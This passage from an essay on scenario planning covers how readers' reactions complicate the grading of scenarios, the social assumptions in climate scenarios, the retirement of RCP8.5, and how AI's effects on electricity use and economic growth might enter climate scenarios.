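In the AI chain, people can react at every step. Hobbs and colleagues report that scaling laws still drive developers' investment in larger training runs. If investors believe a scenario of rapid progress, they may pay for the chips that make it come true, or for chips that nobody needs. If two governments each read a scenario in which the other builds a decisive AI system in 2029, both might start crash programmes and set off an arms race that neither had planned. Another pair of governments might read the same scenario and negotiate.

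This makes scenarios hard to judge afterwards. If a bank reads a scenario about a supplier failure, adds a backup and then survives an outage, someone grading the scenario would see that the disaster didn't happen. To learn whether the scenario was useful, the grader would need to know what the bank would have done without it.

### The social half of climate scenarios

Climate scenarios share most of these problems, because their social assumptions have no physical baseline either. Emissions depend on population, economic growth, technology costs and politics, inputs that MIT says "don't follow mathematical laws". Estimating how fast countries will abandon coal requires guesses about human behaviour, as does estimating how fast firms will adopt AI.

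Modellers usually produce emissions paths with integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate. In *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, Nappo explains that the economic side is hard to calibrate because modellers have no long records of how quickly societies adopt entirely new energy systems, and they struggle to represent political upheavals or sudden changes in behaviour. He considers it debatable whether these scenarios, considered individually, deserve more trust than expert foresight exercises.

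The social assumptions in climate scenarios matter at least as much as the physics. In MIT's table, the middle of the warming range is 1.7°C in SSP1 and 4.5°C in SSP5, a difference of 2.8°C, while the widest range within a single pathway is 2.4°C. The scenarios are also hard to test, even with the physics, because it can take 15 or 20 years for warming under low and high emissions to diverge noticeably.

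This is a strong reply to anyone who calls climate scenarios scientific and AI scenarios speculative. The distinction holds for the effects of carbon dioxide once it has been emitted, but not for how much people will emit, which the most disputed climate scenario got wrong.

### The retirement of RCP8.5

In 2010, climate researchers began using four representative concentration pathways (RCPs), named after their forcing in 2100. In the highest, RCP8.5, carbon dioxide reaches about 940 ppm by 2100. The simplified formula gives a forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre for carbon dioxide alone, and other influences make up the rest of the 8.5.

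RCP8.5's designers meant it as a high-end case. According to MIT, its warming was at the very high end even among scenarios without major climate policies. Many people nevertheless called it "business as usual", which made an extreme case look like the reference case. Researchers had earlier made a similar mistake with a high-emissions scenario from 1992, often using it as their baseline despite explicit advice to use all six in the set, according to De Pryck and Hulme's book. By 2021, critics had also warned that RCP8.5's assumptions about future coal use were implausible.

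In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published new scenarios for the next round of climate simulations in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They dropped RCP8.5's successor, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions trends. Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the American president responded by posting that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG!"

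He had treated a scenario as a forecast, as the newspaper did with the labour ministry's scenario of a million lost jobs. Gavin (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, says that the change was normal updating and that the hostile account of it was in bad faith. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* says that dropping the scenario was neither new nor controversial among scientists. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, thinks it was huge news. In *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), he says that much of climate research and policy had relied on the retired scenarios for 15 years.

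Changing a scenario when costs and policies change is good practice, but researchers and officials should have stopped calling RCP8.5 business as usual before it was retired. A clear label in the original paper did not prevent the misuse. AI teams that publish an extreme scenario such as Take-Off should expect some readers to drop its qualifications too.

Simulations based on RCP8.5 still show what that much forcing would do, even if the emissions behind it now look implausible. MIT notes that the new highest scenario involves many of the same climate risks, only later. An engineer who had designed a sea wall for RCP8.5 could therefore keep the calculation and apply it to a later date. If GO-Science decided that Take-Off was implausible, planners would not be left with a comparable calculation of what very capable AI would do.

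The seven new scenarios also span a narrower range, with warming of 1.6 to 3.3°C in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The top of the range fell for the first time in four generations of climate modelling. The bottom rose because the world has kept emitting, so the lowest scenario no longer stays below 1.5°C. Pielke reported in July that the final version of the highest scenario had come down again.

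However, IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under a lower emissions scenario, because the climate's response is uncertain. Planners who ruled out warming above 3.3°C would be treating a central estimate as an upper limit.

### Collections without a design

The IPCC also reviews a much larger collection of emissions scenarios from research teams around the world. Nappo describes this collection as unstructured. A scenario must include basic physical and economic indicators and match historical observations, but the IPCC doesn't limit how many a team can submit or plan the mix of scenarios.

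This spares the IPCC from choosing whose scenarios to study, which helps it stay neutral on policy. But the number of scenarios showing an outcome then depends partly on who submitted them. Suppose a collection has 100 scenarios, and one team with an optimistic view of carbon removal contributed 60 of them. The typical scenario will rely on carbon removal, whatever the other teams think. Treating that as evidence that the teams agree would be the same mistake as inferring a 40% risk from two of the five British scenarios.

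Nappo identifies two gaps in such a collection. It tends to lack variety, because whole areas of uncertainty may attract few submissions. According to De Pryck and Hulme's book, for example, the models hardly consider futures without economic growth. It also tends to lack links between global pathways and their effects on particular regions and countries. A structured collection, one of the reforms Nappo considers, could fill some of these gaps by planning the coverage in advance, but someone would then have to decide what to cover, and governments might dispute those decisions.

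An official who counted the runaway accelerations across several sets of AI scenarios would likewise learn mainly what the sets' authors and advisers, some of whom worked on more than one set, find worth describing.

### Adding AI to the climate scenarios

According to a summary on the Stockholm Environment Institute's website, one commentary argues that AI could affect every social driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's climate scenarios obsolete. It calls for climate researchers to include AI in the stories about society from which they calculate emissions.

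Some of AI's effects would be fairly easy to add. The IEA's highest and lowest cases for data-centre electricity use in 2035 differ by about 1,000 TWh. Assuming power stations emit 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the difference would be 0.4 billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of current world emissions.

AI's effect on economic growth could matter far more. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth for 20 years, the world economy would end up 22% larger than without AI and, with the same emissions per unit of output, would emit almost 9 billion tonnes more a year. If AI helped engineers make clean energy much cheaper, emissions could fall. A climate model can estimate a range of warming for either path, but someone has to choose the growth rate. The estimates cited by the World Bank run from 0.07 percentage points a year to about one.
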